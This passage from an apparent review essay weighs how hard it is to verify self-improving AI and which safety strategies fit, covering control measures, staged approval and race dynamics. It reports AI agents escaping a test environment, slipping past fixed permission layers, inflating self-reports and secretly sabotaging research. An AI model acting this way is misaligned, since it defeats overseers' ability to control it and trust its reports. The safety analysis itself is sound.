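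These researchers think the missing piece is a theory of what to prove. Before anyone can prove that a successor is trustworthy, someone has to define what it means for one reasoner to trust another that knows more. The 2025 theorems by Demski and colleagues do this only for idealised agents.

The slow progress since 2013 may mean that the problem is deep and deserves more work, or that general theories of trust are the wrong place to start. Verified compilers, which rebuild themselves without any such theory, are some evidence for the second explanation, but no compiler has to evaluate a successor that is smarter than it is.

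### Systems built to be proved

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes that people use powerful neural networks to discover algorithms and then deploy only the algorithms. A person writes a specification, an AI writes a program together with a proof that it meets the specification, and a checker confirms the proof. Tegmark calls this "vericoding" and says the checker needs only 300 lines of Python. In his group's tests, AI systems completed 27% of vericoding tasks in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verified programs. On the easier task of proving that existing code meets its specification, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

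AI has become much better at writing proofs since that talk, so the success rates are no longer the main uncertainty. Tegmark also conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can turn into code. If this is wrong, the most useful abilities will stay inside the network, and companies will want to deploy the network itself. The test results provide little evidence about the conjecture, because in those tasks people had already written down what the program should do.

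Adam Chlipala would begin with compilers, where engineers already agree on what correctness means. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro applies the same approach to law. He expects liability rules to fail against an advanced AI that can hide its origin, but thinks AI's skill at proving theorems could give people constraints they can trust, through mathematically provable contracts.

Ben Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, defends a design that people can inspect, without requiring a proof of every change. His framework, Hyperon, combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolving programs. People can read its chains of inference and its proposed improvements, which are ordinary programs, so they can follow each gain in ability as it happens. He also says its goal system is built to preserve goals through repeated self-modification, but the essay gives no proof of this. The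 current agents still use an ordinary language model for dialogue, and people can't read that part in the same way.

### One step at a time

Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson, who worked on the system that grows from a small seed program, took the opposite view of proof. Yampolskiy reports that they insisted a system has to program itself by experiment because this is the only tractable approach.

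Weston and Foerster (2025), both at Meta, rely on people as well as experiments. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, they call for AI that does research with people at every stage, from choosing the problem to analysing the errors. They argue that collaboration will be faster and safer because AI is not yet mature enough to improve itself fully and can easily become misaligned. For systems that change their own algorithms or architecture, they list safety, correctness and the interpretability of the changes as open issues. They hope that AI with superhuman skill in machine-learning theory could help make AI provably safe.

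Their plan depends on people having a real part in each step, and that part is shrinking. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that Anthropic said Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, sees this as a continuation of existing practice, since models have helped write their successors' code for years. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, sees full autonomy approaching and calls it "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

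In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, Schlak (2026) spoke to researchers who disagree about how much is left to solve. Jeff Clune, who co-founded a company to build self-improving AI, said that solutions exist for all the obstacles and only need refining. He put the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. His forecast is about capability, and such a system could arrive without anyone being able to verify it.

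Zitong Yang, who was about to join OpenAI, told Schlak that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification". If an AI cannot tell whether its work is good, the process may stop after the first loop. But the agents that wrote their own tests for Atari games kept going even when their programs played badly.

### No framework for judging the outcome

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that people do not yet know how to think about what recursive self-improvement would lead to. In October 2026 he joined a working group at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The group had to specify when it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. One member withdrew because he could not imagine any reasonable list of conditions. The others listed conditions in a spreadsheet. Some were concrete, such as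 reducing weaknesses in cybersecurity, while others required a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity. One member also wanted assurance that the AI would not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes.

Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so much because people were imagining different outcomes. The process might stall. It might produce a much stronger version of today's AI that still acts mainly through computers, or AI that runs factories and robots but reasons in terms people can understand. Or it might produce AI that sees the world in a way people cannot grasp at all. Asking people for their opinion would then be like asking a dog, which can show whether it wants dinner before a walk, to help decide whether its family should move to Japan or Turkey.

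Conitzer finds hints of this last outcome in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The AI in their story starts thinking in a language that differs from ours in content, so safeguards that look for bad thoughts stop working. Anthropic's June essay describes a much less extreme future, in which elections and long-term drug studies still take as long as they do now.

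The evidence needed depends on how AI develops. Cybersecurity tests are very informative if AI stays mostly digital, but nobody can write an adequate specification for an AI whose concepts nobody can understand. Conitzer doesn't know how anyone would show that the AI will keep reasoning in familiar terms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes recursive improvement as "poorly understood" and as a major source of uncertainty in forecasts. A company can still prove that its agent obeys file permissions without settling any of this, but it can't be sure that file permissions will still matter.

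Many people in and around the leading companies hope to have AI do the alignment research. Conitzer argues that fully automating it would be a contradiction in terms. Once people start the process and take no further part, the system they started is either aligned or not, so building it was their last piece of alignment work. An AI that simulated people faithfully could in effect keep consulting them. But a less faithful simulation would depend on a learned model of people, the kind of component that has to be right for the system to be aligned.

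This objection does not apply if people stay involved, and Conitzer welcomes AI's help on those terms. But people might not be able to keep up. Even an experienced judge may hesitate to grant bail when a simple program labels a defendant "high-risk". People would find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI that vouched for its even more capable successor. Conitzer has the impression that the researchers keenest on automated alignment do not feel ready for recursive self-improvement today.

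### Whether there is a "self" to verify

Some writers think the question wrongly assumes that AI would improve by modifying itself. In his 2018 EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler described AI research as a collection of fairly narrow technical tasks. Automating some of them speeds up the development of AI, which can then automate more. This recursive improvement needs no agent that is trying to become more intelligent. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a summary of his recent writing, includes the claim that recursive improvement looks much more inevitable than recursive *self*-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also describes a process that can run across AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together.

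Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is and where its improvements come from. A loop can improve a system when an automatic signal, such as a passed test, replaces a person's judgement. Coding and mathematics have good signals of this kind, but choosing a research direction does not. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers submitted to a 2026 conference, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but kept following approaches that had clearly failed.

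That evidence is about agents working alone, and companies can have a person step in when an approach reaches a dead end. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) similarly argues that none of the sceptics' strongest results limits what self-improvement can achieve under human direction. Those results include evidence that systems get worse when they train on their own output without an outside signal.

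If Drexler and Salvaggio are right, people should verify the organisation as well as the model. They would check who approves changes, which tests those people rely on, and whether anyone still understands the results. These checks are useful, but they don't replace verifying the model, because the organisation still needs evidence about what each new model will do before deciding whether to accept it.

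### Interviews with AI researchers

Nobody knows how common each of these views is. The most relevant evidence comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026). They invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

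The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, which does the same again, faster and better, until the process no longer needs people. They asked, "Do you expect this dynamic? Are you skeptical of parts?" They also asked how worried participants were about AI systems that contribute to AI research, compared with other AI risks. An optional question concerned a treaty under which AIs "should not be able to copy or improve themselves autonomously".

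Twenty of the 25 experts named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, though 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

None of the 14 questions was about whether anyone could verify a system that modifies itself. The closest result is that 17 participants feared AI would develop faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Two others said the hardest part of generating research ideas is validation, meaning telling good ideas from bad ones, but that concerns whether AI can improve itself rather than whether people can check the result.

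Field and colleagues looked for people who had published on the subject or attended related workshops, and found ten of the 25 through personal networks and recommendations, so the sample was not random. One author developed the categories alone, and Claude sorted the answers for the figures. The interviews took place before most of the 2026 results. Two earlier studies, with eight and five researchers, mainly covered bottlenecks and forecasts.

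### The premises that divide them

Much of the disagreement is over four questions. Few of these experts have answered all four directly, so some entries in the table are inferred from their arguments.

| View | Can a guarantee be useful without a full specification? | Do small steps keep evidence valid? | Can the checker stay outside the loop? | Could people recover from one failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
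| Impossible in principle | No, not for superintelligence | No | No, each checker needs another | No |
| Theory is missing | Only with a theory of what to preserve | Only if each version preserves the right property | Not if the system must judge its successor | Probably not |
| Build systems to be proved | Yes, for chosen properties | Yes, if each step has a proof | Yes, as a small proof checker | Proofs should prevent the failure |
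| One step at a time | Yes | Mostly | Partly, with people and AI working together | Mostly, if people notice early |
| No framework yet | Depends on the outcome | Unknown | Doubtful if the process is fast | Unknown |
| No single "self" | Yes, task by task | Only where the signals are good | Yes, while people direct the work | Depends on the organisation |

Guaranteeing one property of a system is much easier than guaranteeing everything it might do. Tegmark wants proofs about tools with definite jobs. Goertzel thinks an AI need not share all human values as long as it never seriously harms humanity. That is a smaller demand, but it is still very hard to write in a form that a program can check. One forecaster told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a legal limit on AI is, the less it has to do with the danger it is meant to prevent. Specifications have the same problem. The rule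 about approvals in the file store was precise enough to prove, but it left out what people meant by approval.

Keeping changes small matters less when each change comes with a proof. If each new version of a compiler is proved correct, its correctness doesn't depend on whether one line changed or a thousand. With tests, people have to hope that most of the old evidence still applies, and gradual change can make this hope look more reasonable than it is. One company researcher in the interviews named three milestones: people can no longer understand how a model works, the model stops reasoning in readable text, and it achieves things it could not explain to people even if it tried. A system could reach any of these through small changes, and evidence that depended on understanding the system would then no longer be valid.

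Goertzel's *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* gives a small, informal example of why the checker should be outside the self-modifying system. A colleague asked Max, an agent that can modify its own code, to audit seven of its beliefs about itself. According to Max, five of them were inflated, its own audit caught none, and another colleague's questions exposed the problem. Max said in one message that this colleague caught five, and in another that the colleague caught two.

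Goertzel used language models to turn the lesson into mathematics. Let $H_r$ be the amount of hidden error after $r$ audits, $\theta$ the share of it that each audit can expose, and $\alpha$ the fraction of the exposed error that the agent repairs. If the audits themselves introduce no errors, then

$$H_r\le(1-\alpha\theta)^r H_0.$$

If each audit exposes two-sevenths of the remaining error and the agent repairs all of it, less than 4% of the original error remains after ten audits. If $\theta$ is zero, as Max estimated for its own audits, repeating them never helps. Goertzel therefore wants audits to run on a schedule, whether or not the agent suspects a problem. Max later reported that it had built parts of such a system but was not yet running them continuously. This is one anecdote, and most of its figures come from the agent, but it agrees with better-controlled experiments on agents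 that write their own tests.

Tegmark and Conitzer can both be right. Tegmark is talking about checking proofs, which a proof checker can easily do without understanding the system that produced them, while Conitzer is talking about judging whether a superhuman AI's recommendations are wise, which requires understanding them.

Whether people can recover from a failure has the largest effect on the other answers. If they can, tests with a known error rate may be good enough, and people can use each mistake to improve the next gate. If one failure is final, even a very reliable gate may be unacceptable. Goertzel points out that people can patch a hacked computer but cannot take back a released virus. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July was recoverable, although Schlak reports that nobody discovered it for several days. It is a poor guide to failures by much more capable systems, which might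 hide for longer or do irreversible damage.

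## What the difficulty implies for the choice of safety strategy

Proposed safety strategies range from forbidding self-modification to letting AI systems check one another. Each strategy makes sense only if verification is about as hard as the strategy's supporters think.

### Doing without self-modification

Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, an entry on a website where Yudkowsky wrote about AI alignment, describes a very cautious way to build a powerful AI. Engineers use only algorithms that people understand, and gain extra ability by running them on a very large computer cluster. People monitor the system continuously. It does not rewrite itself, so its designers have to verify only one version, and the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise because the system has no successor to approve.

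Following this rule means giving up whatever ability self-modification would have added. Nobody knows how much that is, so nobody knows whether a project that followed the rule could keep up with one that didn't. The entry gives this as one reason MIRI did not limit its research to such designs.

A ban is also harder to enforce than it looks, because an agent can change how it works by building tools. Suppose the company forbids its file-store agent to edit the planning module. The agent can still save a script that turns requests into plans and run it whenever a request arrives, which gives it a new planner without changing the module. The ban therefore has to cover everything the agent builds and then relies on, and the people looking for such tools may miss some.

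In the discussion below the entry, Paul Christiano doubts that self-modification deserves special treatment. Engineers already use AI tools to build AI, and people will contribute less as the tools improve. Christiano argues that if people can control this year's systems, letting those systems help design next year's adds little difficulty, and that if they can't, they have already lost, whether or not the systems modify themselves. Yudkowsky replies that AI will be much better at making AI more capable than at keeping it under control. EURISKO, for instance, managed some self-improvement, but Lenat had to handle every control problem.

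Yudkowsky expected AI to help "not at all" with control. That now looks too pessimistic, since agents prove software correct and find errors in one another's proofs. But Christiano conceded that while engineers can measure whether a new AI is more capable, they may have to ask a person whether it is under control. The self-rewriting agents had this problem when their benchmark scored whether code worked but not whether it was secure.

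Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* proposes avoiding self-modifying agents without stopping automated research. AI would consist of separate services, such as translation, including one that develops new services. Drexler argues that strongly self-modifying agents become less useful as they become easier to build, because by then people will probably already have highly capable services. In the file store, one service could draft plans and another could check approvals, so the company could replace the first without verifying the second again.

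This is a good strategy if people can specify narrow tasks and keep the services apart. But companies have a reason to merge services, since many customers would rather have one agent that does the whole job. Drexler accepts that the services could help somebody build a dangerous agent, and that they reduce but don't solve the problem of controlling such agents.

Some people want governments to impose limits. In September 2026, a group of heads of state published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which calls for managing AI risk internationally. Responding for the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) welcomed the leaders' call for an international institution, but wanted countries to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement until researchers have made it safe. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged the same.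 Brakel also wanted governments to invest in hardware verification technology, which would help the United States and China check that both were keeping an agreement.

These limits make sense if nobody can yet verify a self-improving system and a failure could be irreversible. But they would delay useful research, and they require an agreed test for when such systems have become safe. Conitzer's working group could not produce such a test.

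Many people also doubt that anyone would comply. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic would support a pause only if several well-funded labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions. To bring about a coordinated pause, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes that the US pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

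"Zero chance" was too strong, because OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training later in 2026. But these were short delays by individual companies, so they are weak evidence that rival countries could maintain a halt for years.

### A fixed level inside a changing system

A less drastic strategy lets a system change most of itself but keeps one "meta level", which governs how the rest may learn and change, fixed. This is a good choice if engineers can state and prove a few important properties but have no general theory of how a reasoner can trust its successors. They don't need that theory because no version of the system ever has to approve a replacement for the fixed level.

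Like any trusted core, the fixed level never improves. This hardly matters if it contains only a permission system, but if it contains the learning algorithm, a rival system that keeps improving its own algorithm may eventually become more capable.

The main objection is that the system may find a way around the fixed level. Even if the company put its permission system on a separate computer where the agent has no right to change anything, the agent might get in through a bug, as OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July. It could also persuade an employee to approve a harmful deletion. And if nobody understands the trained network, nobody can rule out that it has learned to look for ways to improve itself that the fixed level doesn't control.

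Engineers can address the first danger well because it is now practical to prove that small pieces of software enforce a boundary. They have no comparable proof about employees or trained networks. A core can therefore reliably enforce a narrow rule, provided that the hardware and software around it are sound. A fixed learning algorithm is much less likely to keep a system's goals fixed, because the learned goals are in the part that changes.

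### Stages with outside approval

Companies can also allow self-improvement one stage at a time and require evidence before each new stage. This works if assessors can learn enough about each model before it helps build the next, and if people can repair any failure the assessors miss.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards before release for models that reach "High" capability, and during development for models that reach "Critical" capability. An internal group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

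In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

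OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next. Frontier models are trained without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. These measures limit the damage a model can do during training, but they do little to show whether it will build a trustworthy successor.

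Safety monitoring during development requires about 20% more computing power, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. A company that does this alone may fall behind, which is one reason OpenAI wants common rules. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that developers would have to show at each capability threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't specify where the threshold lies or how a developer would pass.

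Outside assessors could make such checks more credible. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a November pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it might help competitors.

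Anthropic's other recent measures concern the pace of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, argued in September that companies must slow capability growth so that risk prevention can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation at the end of November, including embedded evaluators and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Amodei also notes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommends steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry.

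As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per generation of Claude far too short. If a rapid process needed six more generations to reach a dangerous level, as Häggström supposes it might, 14-day waits would add 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, far longer than the US lead over China, so a domestic slowdown would not be enough.

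The value of a longer wait depends on how the testers use it. Suppose a new version of the file-store agent handles 10,000 real requests a day on a copy of the store and causes no catastrophe for 14 days. The company can then be 95% confident that the catastrophe rate is below about 1 in 47,000. After 90 days, the figure is about 1 in 300,000. Simulated requests can run in parallel, so more computers could provide the same number of tests within days. People trying to work out why a model behaved strangely cannot speed up in the same way, so a longer wait is most valuable for this work.

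Stages also need clear boundaries. Through its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, the Institute for Security and Technology aims to set practical risk thresholds with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies. It notes that nobody has agreed which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which set-ups need stronger safeguards. The institute expects recursive self-improvement to come through many small improvements to models and tools, not in one breakthrough. A company could therefore move well beyond routine development without any single step looking large enough to require approval.

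### Keeping people in every step

Weston and Foerster want companies to train AI specifically to do research with people, as they have trained it to write code. They propose new benchmarks for this skill. Success would mean better research rather than more papers.

They still expect the process to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, but people would have had a chance to change direction at every step and would have learned more along the way. Co-improvement would therefore let people approach the problem of verification with more knowledge, though verification would still be necessary.

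The strategy assumes that people's contributions will remain worth waiting for, as they have been so far. When Anthropic's researchers had already chosen a strong next step, the company's models proposed a better one only about a fifth of the time. Conitzer adds that leading models have recently failed in ways that, as far as he can tell, nobody clearly anticipated, such as reasoning their way out of their own safety training. People are more likely to recognise a new kind of failure if they are closely involved.

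The pressure to remove human reviewers will grow as AI gets faster, though. Suppose each research step takes an AI one day and a human reviewer another day. Removing the reviewer would make the work twice as fast. If the AI becomes ten times faster, a step takes 1.1 days with the reviewer and 0.1 days without, so removing the reviewer would make the work 11 times as fast.

Drexler proposes separating participation in research from guiding and monitoring it. People could guide and monitor from outside the main research loop, so the loop would not have to wait for them. However, this gives up Weston and Foerster's central idea of involving people in every step. It also works best for basic research, where a mistake found a week later has usually done no harm.

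### When a checked model may check the next

Many researchers expect to hand some of the checking to AI because people will not keep up. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that capabilities could advance faster than people can measure them, assess the risks and test safeguards. It also notes that as AI takes over more of the work, each generation has more influence on the next. An early error in the checking could therefore affect many later models.

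Suppose some versions have a flaw that spoils their judgement of their successors. Let $b_n$ be the probability that version $n$ has the flaw. If version $n$ is sound, its successor has the flaw with probability $\varepsilon$. If version $n$ has the flaw, its successor has it with probability $q$. Then

$$b_{n+1}=(1-b_n)\,\varepsilon+b_n\,q.$$

Suppose the first version is sound, and each sound version has a 1% chance, $\varepsilon$, of producing a flawed successor. Let $q$ be the chance that a flawed version's successor is also flawed. If $q$ is also 1%, because somebody else checks the successors of flawed versions, the risk of a flawed version stays at 1% in every generation. If $q$ is 90%, the risk rises to 6% after ten generations and levels off at 9%, and a flaw lasts ten generations on average. If $q$ is 100%, flaws never go away, and every chain of versions eventually acquires one.

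Checking one model thoroughly and letting it approve all the others isn't enough, because the chain can fail even if the first model is very reliable. The company also has to keep $q$ low. It could use a checker from another developer, or one that people have verified separately, and plant known errors to see whether the checker finds them. A trusted older model can help, but it may not understand the work of a much more capable successor.

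Even a flawed model can safely help prove that its successor respects file permissions if a small proof checker can verify the proof. No such checker exists for judging whether the successor has good goals.

Conitzer considers automated alignment research better than nothing if people are going to start recursive self-improvement anyway, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary". That description is fair for systems that only AI can evaluate. For narrower tasks, people can measure how often an AI checker is wrong and extend its role as far as the measurements justify.

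### An AI that would rather not improve itself

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a capable AI would face the same difficulty as people do. The usual case for AI risk holds that a more capable system may have different goals from its creators and may disempower them to pursue those goals. Salib points out that the creator could also be an AI.

In Salib's example, an AI that makes paper clips designs a better one. If it gives the new AI its own goal, "maximise the paper clips that I make", the word "I" refers to the new AI, and the two compete for metal. Sharing a single reward signal may not solve the problem, because an AI may learn to value something that merely went along with reward during training. The first AI may have learned to value bending metal, while the second discovers that casting is faster and learns to value casting. To prevent this, the first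 AI would have to find its own goals among billions of learned numbers, which is as hard for it as for people.

The outcome depends on the order in which AI systems acquire three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning a successor. Salib expects recognition to come first because it is easiest. Most people can follow the argument about AI risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that reached roughly human level would then stop improving itself until it had solved alignment, which would give people time to solve it too. If alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, that would also be good news, because people can already improve AI and so could probably solve alignment.

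Salib accepts that people may go on making AI more capable whatever the AI prefers. This has happened, and AI systems do much of the work because companies tell them to. That doesn't refute the argument, which concerns AI that pursues its own goals and understands that a successor may not share them. But it means nobody can rely on the systems companies are building now to be reluctant to make AI more capable.

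The argument is also much weaker for shallow modifications. An agent that rewrites its scaffold keeps the same weights, so its goals are less likely to change. A reluctant AI might still take the risk if the alternative is worse. Suppose it expects its developers to replace it with a model that has a 10% chance of sharing its goals. Designing a successor with a 40% chance is then the better option.

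Reluctance would not necessarily make an AI easier to control, either. Salib suggests that AI systems might stop people from building more capable ones by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. That might prevent a catastrophe, but the developers would have an AI that secretly sabotages its work.

### Two parties deciding whether to start

A company that would prefer to wait may start anyway because it expects a rival to. Conitzer models this as a game in which each of two parties either starts recursive self-improvement or waits. Starting gives a party a benefit of 1, and the first process does expected damage $r$ to both parties. Conitzer works out two extreme cases, one in which a second process doubles the damage and one in which it adds none. Writing $s$ for the extra damage from the second process covers both cases, with $s=r$ in the first and $s=0$ in the second. Each cell gives A's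 payoff, then B's:

| | B starts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | $1-r-s,\ 1-r-s$ | $1-r,\ -r$ |
| A waits | $-r,\ 1-r$ | $0,\ 0$ |

Suppose the damage doubles and $r$ is 3/4. If B starts, A gets −1/2 by starting and −3/4 by waiting. If B waits, A gets 1/4 by starting and 0 by waiting. A does better by starting either way, and so does B, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both get −1/2 when they could have had 0. If $r$ is only 1/4, each gains 1/2 when both start. If $r$ is 3/2, starting leaves a party worse off whatever the other does.

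Now suppose the second process adds no damage, perhaps because such processes are either all safe or all catastrophic. With $r$ at 3/2, A should wait if B waits, since starting would give −1/2 instead of 0. But if B starts, A gets −1/2 by starting too and −3/2 by waiting. This is a Stag Hunt. It is stable for both parties to wait or for both to start, but starting is worse for everyone.

Conitzer compares the second case to neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light large candles anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too. He suggests that they could come to light large candles out of habit, because small ones had never caused a fire. AI companies may likewise have become used to pushing ahead when the risks were smaller.

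He thinks the truth probably lies between his two cases. In general, starting is the better choice against a rival that waits if $r<1$, and against a rival that starts if $s<1$. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when $r<1<r+s$, and a Stag Hunt when $s<1<r$.

The source of the difficulty affects which kind of agreement would work. If nobody can verify any self-improving system, one process may be about as dangerous as two. Each party then wants to wait if it is confident the other will too, so inspections and hardware verification could be enough. If the danger comes mostly from each developer's separate mistakes, a second process adds much more risk. In that case, when $r$ is below 1, each party would gain by breaking the agreement, so the agreement needs penalties as well as inspections.

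The model assumes that both parties agree on $r$. A company that estimates $r$ at 1/4 will start even if its rival estimates it at 3/2 and would rather wait. Better evidence about the risk could therefore make an agreement possible, even if it didn't make any system safer.

### Choosing before the difficulty is known

Companies and governments have to choose a safety strategy now, without knowing how hard verification will be. Some measures are useful however hard it is. A protected permission system costs little compared with training a model, and outside assessors can stop a bad step if they have enough access and the power to refuse approval. Neither is enough if verification is impossible, and both would do harm if people took them as proof of safety. Research on specifications and preparations for an international halt are also worth funding in every case. It is hard to justify a complete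 ban if failures are recoverable, or handing all the checking to AI unless people can measure its errors.

| How hard is verification? | Avoid self-modification | Fixed core | Stages with outside approval | People in every step | AI checks AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible for very capable systems | Best choice | Helps below that level | Helps if assessors can refuse for good | Not enough | Only below that level |
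| Possible, but the theory is missing | Best choice for now | Helps with narrow rules | Helps | Helps find the theory | Only for proofs |
| Feasible for chosen properties | Costs more than necessary | Best choice | Helps with what the proofs leave out | Needed for specifications | Yes, for proofs |
| Tests are good enough and failures are recoverable | Costs more than necessary | Helps protect the tests | Best choice | Helps while people add something | Yes, with measured errors |
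| Useful whatever the answer? | No | Yes, for narrow rules | Yes, if assessors can refuse | Mostly | Only for proofs and measured tasks |
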